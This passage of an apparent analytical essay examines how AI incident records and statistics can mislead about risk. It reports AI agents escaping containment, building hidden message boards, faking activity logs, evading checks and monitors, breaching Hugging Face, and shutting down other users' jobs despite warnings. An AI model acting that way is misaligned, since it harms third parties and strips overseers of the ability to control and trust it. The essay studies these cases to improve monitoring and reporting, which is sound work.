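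Whether it works depends on what the first few failures cost. Suppose each failure has a chance s of being a disaster. If it isn't one, engineers have a chance p of finding a lasting repair, and otherwise they carry on until the next failure. The chance that a disaster comes before the repair is then

s / (s + (1 − s)p)

| Chance that a failure is a disaster (s) | Chance of disaster before repair if p is 10% | Chance of disaster before repair if p is 50% |
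|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 18% |

As in Bishop's argument about aircraft fleets, the frequency of failures doesn't appear in the formula. A lower incident rate postpones the disaster or the repair but doesn't affect which comes first. Developers can improve their chances only by learning more from each failure or by making each failure less dangerous. More capable models tend to raise s, so a developer has to learn more from each failure just to keep the risk the same.

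OpenAI's handling of the paused model is a good example of learning. OpenAI noticed the failures, paused access, and changed several things before restoring it. It reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had several less serious failures to learn from and made little use of them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the message board again, and they decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team closed one known weakness and rebuilt the service, but its leaders did not know how significant the message board was. By July 8, the agents had built a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face over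 the following days, and OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

According to thezvi, iterative deployment can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but if they patch one symptom after another they are "sitting on a time bomb". The repair in early July addressed only a symptom, because it closed one route without reducing the agents' willingness to look for another. Thezvi thinks OpenAI made a similar mistake with the paused model when it returned the model to use with better monitoring, although the model still tried to get around restrictions.

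OpenAI's evidence is mixed. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones. OpenAI judged everything the new safeguards missed to be of low severity, but in one of those cases the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, and the command happened to time out. OpenAI also already knew about these situations, so the replay provides little evidence about new kinds of failure. OpenAI did train the model to behave better, which is more than patching. Still, thezvi reasonably doubts that poor memory for instructions was the main problem, since in at least one case the model wrote explicitly that it was evading a check.

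The breach is more worrying for the assumption that starting small keeps s low. Only OpenAI's researchers were using the prototype that led the attack, and the company never intended to release it, yet it still harmed other companies. Restricting the number of users limits the damage only if the agents stay where their developers put them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. The agents chose Hugging Face because they inferred that it held information about their test. OpenAI had done nothing to ensure that the target could defend itself, but Hugging Face happened to be a technology company that could detect and contain the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

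OpenAI now calls the breach a "warning shot". It has since taken the prototype out of use and suspended some training, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When the most serious kind of alert goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That would have been quick enough at Hugging Face, where the intrusion unfolded over days, but too slow for a failure like Ariane 5's, where the rocket began to break up a little over two seconds after losing guidance.

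## Which failures never reach the incident record?

OpenAI's 30-minute rule starts with an alert, so it can't help with failures that trigger no alert. They don't enter the incident rate either. Every record leaves out some failures, and how much this matters depends on why they are missing.

### When the missing cases are the bad ones

Suppose engineers run ten pumps for 1,000 hours. Four fail, at 200, 400, 600 and 800 hours, and the other six are still running when the test ends. Statisticians call the lifetimes of those six censored, because the engineers know only that each is longer than 1,000 hours. Averaging the four known lifetimes gives 500 hours, which is far too pessimistic because it ignores the pumps that lasted longest. If the failure rate is constant, statisticians usually divide the total running time by the number of failures instead. The ten pumps ran for a total of 8,000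 hours and four failed, so the estimate is one failure every 2,000 hours.

This works as long as the reason a pump left the test has nothing to do with its condition. But suppose a technician pulled the six pumps at 1,000 hours because they had begun to rattle, and each would have failed within another 50 hours. The log contains the same numbers and the formula still gives 2,000 hours, although the ten pumps would have lasted at most 830 hours on average. Statisticians call this informative censoring. Similarly, when a user stops an AI agent because it has started to behave strangely, the log shows a short task with no incident.

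The engineers at least know that six pumps are missing from the list of failures. With AI systems, a whole failure mode may be absent without anyone suspecting it. Take an agent that is prone to deleting the wrong files. Its incident record could be clean for any of these reasons:

| The failure mode is | What happens |
|---|---|
| Masked | The agent tries to delete the files, but a permission setting blocks it |
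| Undetected | The agent deletes the files and nobody notices |
| Unreported | An employee notices, restores the files from a backup and tells nobody |
| Not yet triggered | Nobody has given the agent a task that involves deleting files |

Ariane 4 flights had not triggered the fault in Ariane 5's guidance software. The other three reasons a failure can go unrecorded can apply even if the conditions of use never change.

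### The Therac-25

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had reused software from earlier machines, including the Therac-20. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the settings were unsafe. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis ignored software faults, on the grounds that testing and field use had already reduced them.

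Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account of the Therac-25 radiation therapy accidents in 1993. One fault appeared when an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but part of the machine kept the X-ray setting, which uses a far stronger beam. In Tyler, Texas, two patients died in 1986 after the machine delivered that beam without the equipment that normally spreads it out. Operators became more likely to trigger the fault as they got faster at typing.

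A physicist in Chicago then found the same fault in a Therac-20, where it only blew fuses. The fuses could blow three times a week while new students were learning to use the machine, and then not again for months. The fault hurt nobody because the hardware shut off the beam.

The Therac-20's good safety record was accurate, but it described the software and the interlocks together. Suppose the software produces a dangerous setting once in 10,000 treatments and the interlocks stop 999 out of 1,000 of these. The machine will then injure one patient in 10 million treatments. Without the interlocks, the same software will injure one in 10,000. AECL could have learned of this danger by counting blown fuses, but not by counting injuries.

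Current AI models also run behind safeguards. The models involved in the incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were running without the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. That is good for users, but a clean record with the filters on is weak evidence about the model itself, so learning about the model requires counting what the filters block.

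Poor reporting made the Therac-25 more dangerous too. After the first accident in Tyler, AECL's engineers reportedly told the hospital that they knew of no other overdoses, although three had already occurred elsewhere. At the time, US law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries from medical devices.

### How detection changes the rate

The detection probability is the chance that an incident which occurs is noticed and recorded. It links the rate in the record to the rate in the world:

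recorded rate = true rate × detection probability

Suppose an agent causes 100 incidents per million tasks, year after year. In the first year its developer detects 80% of them, so the recorded rate is 80 per million. Then the developer switches to a cheaper monitor that detects only 20%. The recorded rate falls by 75%, to 20 per million, even though the agent is no safer.

Better monitoring can make a safer agent look more dangerous. If the true incident rate halves from 100 to 50 while detection improves from 20% to 80%, the recorded rate doubles from 20 to 40. This also gives companies an incentive to monitor less, since that is the easiest way to improve the published figure.

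Imperfect detection also weakens a record with no incidents. If a monitor catches a fraction d of incidents, recorded incidents arrive at a rate of λd, and t hours without one put the 95% upper bound on λ at

3/(dt)

As of March 2026, OpenAI's monitor had raised no alerts of the highest severity. If the monitor missed nothing, the upper bound on the rate of such cases is about one in 7 million. If it catches only one such case in ten, the bound rises to about one in 670,000. If it can't recognize such cases at all, the record provides no bound.

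The detection probability can fall even when the monitor stays the same, because developers fix the failures they can see. Suppose the true rate is 100 incidents per million, made up of 80 obvious incidents that the monitor catches 90% of the time and 20 subtle ones that it catches 5% of the time. The recorded rate is then 73 per million. If the developer eliminates nine tenths of the obvious incidents and none of the subtle ones, the recorded rate drops to about 8. That is an 89% reduction, while the true rate has fallen by 72%, to 28 per million. The monitor now catches only 29% of all incidents, down from 73%. If the developer keeps fixing only what the monitor finds, the recorded rate will approach zero while nearly all of the subtle incidents continue.

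Delay distorts the trend as well. Anthropic discovered one of its four incidents in August 2026, although it had happened in January. Suppose a company has 100 incidents every month and finds 50 of them within the month, 80 within six months and all of them within a year. If it draws a chart at the end of December, with each incident placed in the month when it happened, the line will slope down from nearly 100 in January to 50 in December. The company would see the same decline every year, even though the number of incidents never changed. Insurers have the same problem with claims, so they add an allowance for losses that have occurred but have not yet been reported, based on how late earlier claims arrived. AI developers have hardly any such history from which to estimate an allowance.

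### 133 million exchanges without a log

Sometimes the detection probability is zero for a large part of a system's use. Between May 2025 and April 2026, a setting at Anthropic switched off the filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons, for everyone on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting also switched off logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer.

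That empty log supported no conclusion, but someone who applied the zero-failure formula to it would have concluded that fewer than one exchange in 44 million was dangerous.

Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had sent during those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people were trying to provoke the models. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring if Claude Sonnet 5 didn't miss much. But Anthropic had published a risk report in February, while the gap was still open, and it has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also thinks the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, because the gap lasted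 eleven months, which suggests the company can be slow to notice such problems.

Monitors may also be worst at detecting the most serious cases. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic later tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the incidents it had studied. They caught every incident except this one. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated its actions as having no real effects. The same reasoning can therefore cause a model to do harm and its monitor to miss it, even if the model doesn't mean to mislead anyone.

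### Estimating what everyone missed

Analysts who have two separate ways of finding incidents can estimate the total number with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, they infer that they marked about a fifth of all the fish.

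Suppose a monitor finds 80 incidents, staff report 40, and 32 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 32 of the 40 incidents that staff reported, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there must have been 80 / 0.8 = 100. In general, the estimate is

total = (found by the first method × found by the second) / found by both

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both methods missed another 12. The 95% range for the total is roughly 89 to 112, accounting only for chance.

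The calculation assumes that the two methods miss incidents independently. That is often false, since a failure that leaves no trace in the log is hard for both the monitor and the staff to notice. Suppose there were another 100 incidents that neither method could detect. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 100, half the true total. The estimate would still be far too low if the methods detected a few of these incidents. If the monitor caught 5% of them and staff reported 2%, the expected counts would be 85 and 42, with about 32 on both lists, and the estimate would rise only to 111.

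The estimate can be too high if staff don't report failures the monitor has already flagged. If this reduced the overlap from 32 to 16, the estimate would be 200. Shared blind spots, which make the estimate too low, are probably the bigger problem with AI, especially when one AI model checks another, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

Anthropic's two searches of its transcripts are a rough real example. In the wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found the four incidents the company already knew about, but no others as severe. The formula gives a total of four. But a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, so the overlap is only moderate evidence that the search works well. AI models also did much of the reading both times, so both searches could have missed an incident that such models tend to misread.

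The total also depends on how serious an event must be to count. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes more unintended actions, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the four incidents, and the known cases had minimal effects.

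### The reviews of September 2026

Searches like these rapidly increased the number of known incidents. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that by late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. For example, models had bypassed safeguards, set up message boards, and tried to avoid monitors. Mills's sources expected the total to keep rising.

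This figure includes unsuccessful attempts, and most of the episodes caused no known harm, so comparing it with the handful of incidents known in July doesn't show that models had become thousands of times more dangerous. Some of the episodes came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its closed environment in 1.5% of runs of one kind of test, but the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 670,000 runs would produce about 10,000 attempts, and the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more.

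Rates from such tests are hard to compare even with one another. Anthropic cautions that one model may seem better behaved than another partly because researchers haven't found the version of the test most likely to make it misbehave. A falling rate could therefore mean that the models improved or that the tests became less effective at eliciting misbehavior.

The number of outside parties OpenAI notified grew in the same way. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by September 26 OpenAI had notified dozens of parties possibly affected by its models. A week later, the number was over 100, according to *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026). OpenAI was working through 50 petabytes of old data at a cost of $500,000 a day, and nothing suggests that the models behaved worse that week.

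This process may well produce a decline before long. OpenAI started with the cases in which its models may have broken through someone's security or disrupted an online service, so later disclosures will tend to be milder even if the models haven't changed. The company will presumably also stop spending $500,000 a day at some point, and then it will find fewer old incidents. Some people at OpenAI expect future disclosures to be less severe because controls have improved and because the test that led to the Hugging Face breach was unusual. They may be right, but milder disclosures alone would not confirm their explanation.

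### Public incident databases

Outsiders often turn to public databases, which collect AI incidents mainly from the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one, which has an entry for the breach dated July 21, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). A second entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), appeared a month later and combines the same breach with incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Both summaries are AI-generated.

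Better editing could fix the double counting, but the database also doesn't record how many tasks AI systems performed, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from its entries. The share of incidents that journalists cover probably changes over time too. After the Hugging Face breach, an escaped agent was front-page news, while a similar event a year earlier might have gone unreported.

Pan and colleagues therefore use such narratives only to classify the causes of failures and decline to calculate rates from them. Databases are good for that purpose because one well-described case is enough to prove that a failure mode exists, and developers can then look for it in their own systems. After OpenAI's disclosure, for example, Anthropic searched its old transcripts in July and found three incidents it hadn't known about.

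### What companies have to report

Laws could produce a better record than the news does, if they covered the right events. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It recognizes four kinds:

- death or injury after someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior
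- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

A California State Senate press release gave "loss of model control" and major cyberattacks as examples of what companies would have to report under the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments then narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

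The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, and its known damage was far from catastrophic. The agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, but they did so during an evaluation. It is debatable whether a hacking test is designed to provoke deception. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. At the same hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

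The public learns little even about the incidents that companies do report. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the state publishes only an annual summary without names. A summary that lists no incidents for 2026 would be consistent with every escape and break-in described here.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to monitor incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), Matias and Zhang criticize the act for relying on the computing power used to train a model, which reveals little about what an agent is allowed to do. They also point out that when people download a model and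 run it on their own computers, its developer can't see or report the incidents.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another.

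The public therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. When KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED warned that the others' silence didn't mean they had none, and Meta disclosed an incident soon afterward. Companies also control what outsiders can investigate. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research who studied the Hugging Face breach could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

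GovAI recommends that mandatory reports include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. A near miss is an event in which something went wrong but a safeguard worked, as when the Therac-20's fuses blew. GovAI also wants rules about what data companies must keep, and trial protections for those that report early and candidly. Under rules like these, the number of reported incidents would jump in the first year, perhaps a hundredfold. Analysts would then have to start a new series, because the new counts would not be comparable with the earlier ones.

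## Do fewer small incidents mean a lower chance of disaster?

Safety managers have long counted near misses, hoping to learn about rare large events from frequent small ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied accidents at about 1,500 organizations. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he concluded in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

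If the ratio of harmless accidents to major injuries were fixed, preventing 90% of the harmless accidents would also prevent 90% of the major injuries. Some safety programs assume this, according to *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?*. A fixed ratio would be convenient for AI developers, who see many small failures and hope never to see a catastrophe.

### When Heinrich's ratio holds

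Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check his figures. But he was writing about accidents that resemble each other, and for those it makes sense that fewer minor accidents would mean fewer serious ones. If workers keep tripping on a broken stair, most will catch the handrail, a few will bruise a knee, and very rarely someone will break their neck. How bad each fall is is a matter of luck, and repairing the stair prevents the minor and serious falls alike.

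Repairing the stair doesn't fix a gas leak, though. Suppose a plant has 300 falls a year, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone, and a 1% chance each year of an explosion that would kill 15 people. On average, falls cause 0.03 deaths a year and explosions cause 0.15, or 0.18 in total. If managers prevent 90% of the falls, the accident rate drops by about 90%, but expected deaths drop by only 15%, to 0.153. The plant will probably go decades without an explosion, so its record will look excellent.

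Most countries' accident statistics form a rough triangle, with more minor accidents than fatal ones, as *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes. This pattern could occur even if minor and fatal accidents had entirely different causes. Better evidence of a link comes from a study of mines, which the US government statistician Patrick Yorio describes in ISHN's *The safety triangle*. It found that less severe events at a mine help predict a later death there. Careless management could well cause both, so a high rate of minor accidents is a useful warning. But reducing minor accidents by, say, handing out better gloves won't necessarily reduce deaths.

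The same distinction applies to AI. OpenAI's moderate-severity alerts gave some warning of the Hugging Face attack because the two had a similar cause. A count of how often a chatbot gets a date wrong probably wouldn't have given any warning of it.

### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid escaped and caught fire.

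The oil industry distinguishes personal safety (preventing accidents such as falls and cuts) from process safety (keeping dangerous materials contained). A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had greatly reduced its personal injury rate before the explosion but had not emphasized process safety. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken the lower injury rate for a sign that its processes were safe too. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of the company.

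A good record may even increase the danger. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that time without a process accident can make people complacent and lead them to "forget to be afraid." They stop understanding what the safety systems are for, let those systems deteriorate, and come to accept departures from safe procedures.

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. BP was leasing the rig from Transocean. The rig had gone seven years without an accident that kept an injured worker off the job, and managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew. Hours before the explosion, the people in charge misread a pressure test whose results indicated that the well wasn't sealed.

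Transocean later told its shareholders that, by its incident statistics, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety. This caused an outcry, but the arithmetic may well have been right, because a death and a sprained wrist each add one to a simple count of incidents. A company that wants to know its risk of an explosion has to count things like leaks, failed alarms and misread pressure tests, even when they hurt nobody.

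### Rarer incidents that do more damage

Bishop writes the accident rate as a product:

accident rate = failure rate × chance that a failure becomes an accident

Anyone who relies on a fixed ratio like Heinrich's assumes that the last term stays constant. Bishop suggests that in aviation, backup systems can reduce it by a factor of at most about 100, and a pilot acting under stress by perhaps another ten. An AI agent's user can likewise step in when something goes wrong. If users stop watching because the agent seldom fails, that protection disappears, and accidents could become more common even as failures become rarer.

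Accidents also differ in how much harm they do. The expected harm per task is the incident rate multiplied by the average severity, as in this example:

| | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million tasks | 100 | 10 |
| Average damage per incident | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected damage per million tasks | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The incident rate has fallen by 90%, but expected harm has risen fivefold. The later agent would be an improvement only if the average damage per incident had grown less than tenfold.

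A customer might not notice the change, because most incidents could be as mild as before. If nine in ten incidents still cost $1,000 and one in ten cost $491,000, the average would be the same $50,000. After 100,000 tasks, the customer would expect to have seen about one incident, and there would be a 90% chance that none of the expensive ones had happened.

### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

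Anthropic thinks something like this happened with Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, the test report published with the model in April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin" on essentially every dimension it could measure. Anthropic also wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

Anthropic reconciles these claims with the comparison to a seasoned mountain guide described earlier. The system card also gives three more specific reasons why the risk can rise even if a model misbehaves less often. A more capable model can do more harm when it misunderstands a request or pursues a bad goal, especially if it is very good at hacking. It often works in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow. And since it is usually reliable, people give it more access and check on it less.

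Early versions of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally, were less prone to unwanted actions than the already released Claude Opus 4.6. But when they did misbehave, the results could be dramatic. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a closed environment and send the researcher a message. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. Another time, a researcher asked the model to stop one test job, and it shut down similar jobs for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

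Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. It had not realized how risky these versions were when it began using them. Its automated audits couldn't easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents occurred. The early versions also scored as safer than Opus 4.6 on every test that isolated the model's own tendencies. Those results were probably correct, but they didn't show how much damage the early versions could do.

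Anthropic changed the training and hasn't seen misbehavior as severe in the final version, although that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. The incidents make it reasonable to judge that greater severity outweighs the lower rate, but the system card gives no figures for average severity, so nobody can check this by multiplying severity by rate.

### Why past losses usually look too small

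Average severity is hard to estimate even with good records. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 incidents cause $1,000 of damage each, and the other one causes $10 million. The true average is about $11,000. But a record of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of including no $10 million incident, and its average is then $1,000, an eleventh of the true figure. Otherwise, the average is over $100,000, which is far too high. These errors cancel out over many records, but an assessor has only one, and its average will probably be too low.

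Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when extreme values are common enough to have this kind of influence. A standard example is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−α). If α is greater than 1, the worst fraction q of losses accounts for this share of the total:

q^(1 − 1/α)

With an α of 1.1, the worst 1% of incidents cause 66% of all damage. Under an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail, they would cause less than 6%. If α is 1 or lower, the expected loss is infinite, and the average recorded loss tends to keep rising as losses accumulate.

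Nobody knows whether damage from AI incidents follows a power law. It could easily be heavy-tailed, because many copies of a model share the same faults and can fail at the same time. Pan and colleagues therefore want AI benchmarks to report severity and the tails of their results instead of averages. Measuring the tail from real incidents would be a terrible approach, because enough large losses would have to happen first.

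### Forecasting the worst case from smaller tests

We can sometimes learn about a rare failure before it happens. Engineers who design a flood wall may have records of only modest floods, so they study how the highest recorded water level rises with the number of years observed, and extend the pattern. This method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

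Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 requests for dangerous information. Because the model chooses its words partly by chance, some of those requests may have been much more likely than others to get a dangerous answer, but the refusals look identical in a log. Jones and colleagues therefore work with the probability p that a given request produces the dangerous answer. When that answer is a specific sentence, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, even if p is far too small to show up in testing.

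They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores, and plot them against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of requests. An invented example shows what this means for the probabilities:

| Requests | Highest chance that any one request produces the dangerous answer |
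|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

Each tenfold increase in requests halves the number of zeros. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Yet according to the forecast, 100,000 requests will probably include one that works about a tenth of the time.

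Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The simpler method does worse because typical requests are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

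The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would, for example, seek power or avoid being shut down, with an average error of five percentage points. However, a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

These forecasts assume that the line stays straight well beyond the number of requests tested, and that requests in use come from the same mix as those in the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test requests to the billions that a popular model receives means forecasting across at least six.

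### When the worst cases don't follow the line

Both assumptions can fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

The forecast tends to be too low if the tail is heavier than the line implies, and too high if it is lighter. The underestimate can be even larger if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately created this problem in a game where a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. If ordinary prompts carry little information about how a model responds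 to such attacks, no method can use them to forecast those responses accurately.

Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model until its worst results lay close to the line, which reduced the squared forecasting error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. But a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. When they trained one without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They also caution that training against a risk score can make the score less reliable, so developers should check the result with tests not used in training.

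In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measure small probabilities with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration when they count those answers. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of one. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

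Their results show how much an ordinary test can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness in word choice, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Wording also made a large difference. A simple paraphrase of one request about spreading xenophobia raised the chance of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to nearly one in five.

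Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among requests they had set aside, with good results, but this was a fairly easy test. The set-aside group was only a little over twice as large as the group they used for the forecast. They also divided 25 rewordings of each request at random between the two groups, so both contained versions of nearly every request.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviors in stages, without access to a model's internals. For example, the method might keep the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generate variations on those, and keep the worst tenth again. If it takes three such rounds to reach the behavior, its probability is about one in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 trials to estimate the probability of excessively long answers, including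 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They offer the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behavior would occur in real use, because the prompts are artificial strings of text.

Williams and colleagues suggest that OpenAI could similarly include extra conversations of the riskier kinds in its deployment simulations and correct for the imbalance afterwards.

All these methods require someone to decide in advance which bad outcome to measure and how to score closeness to it. BP could have applied extreme value theory to its injury records to forecast its worst fall accurately, but to estimate the risk of an explosion, it would have had to measure how close each restart came to overfilling the tower.

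## What does a falling rate show when attackers adapt?

The methods described so far treat failures as accidents. An attacker, however, looks for inputs that make a system fail and uses them on purpose, perhaps waiting until no one is watching. A model that itself behaved strategically would raise a similar problem.

### Failures that people look for

If a program has a fault that only one input in a billion triggers, and users give it a million inputs a day, it will fail about once every three years. But an attacker who finds the fault can trigger it at will. Security engineers use the term "vulnerability" for a fault that attackers can exploit. A vulnerability has no fixed failure rate, so Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound doesn't apply to it.

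Repairs also affect accidents and attacks differently. If engineers remove a fault that causes 90% of accidental failures, the failure rate falls by 90% because users carry on as before, but attackers switch to another weakness. Suppose attackers spend 6,000 hours a year on a service, and the easiest route in takes five hours per break-in, so they break in 1,200 times. If the owner closes that route and the next easiest takes six hours, they will still break in 1,000 times. If it takes 600 hours, they will break in ten times, or not at all if they prefer an easier target. The value of the repair therefore depends on how long the next easiest route takes, and a log of past break-ins contains no information about that because nobody has used that route yet.

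Attackers can also copy one another's methods with little effort, so breaches tend to cluster. A thousand breaches through the same vulnerability violate the Poisson assumption that events are independent, and they provide little information about other vulnerabilities.

### Counting effort instead of hours

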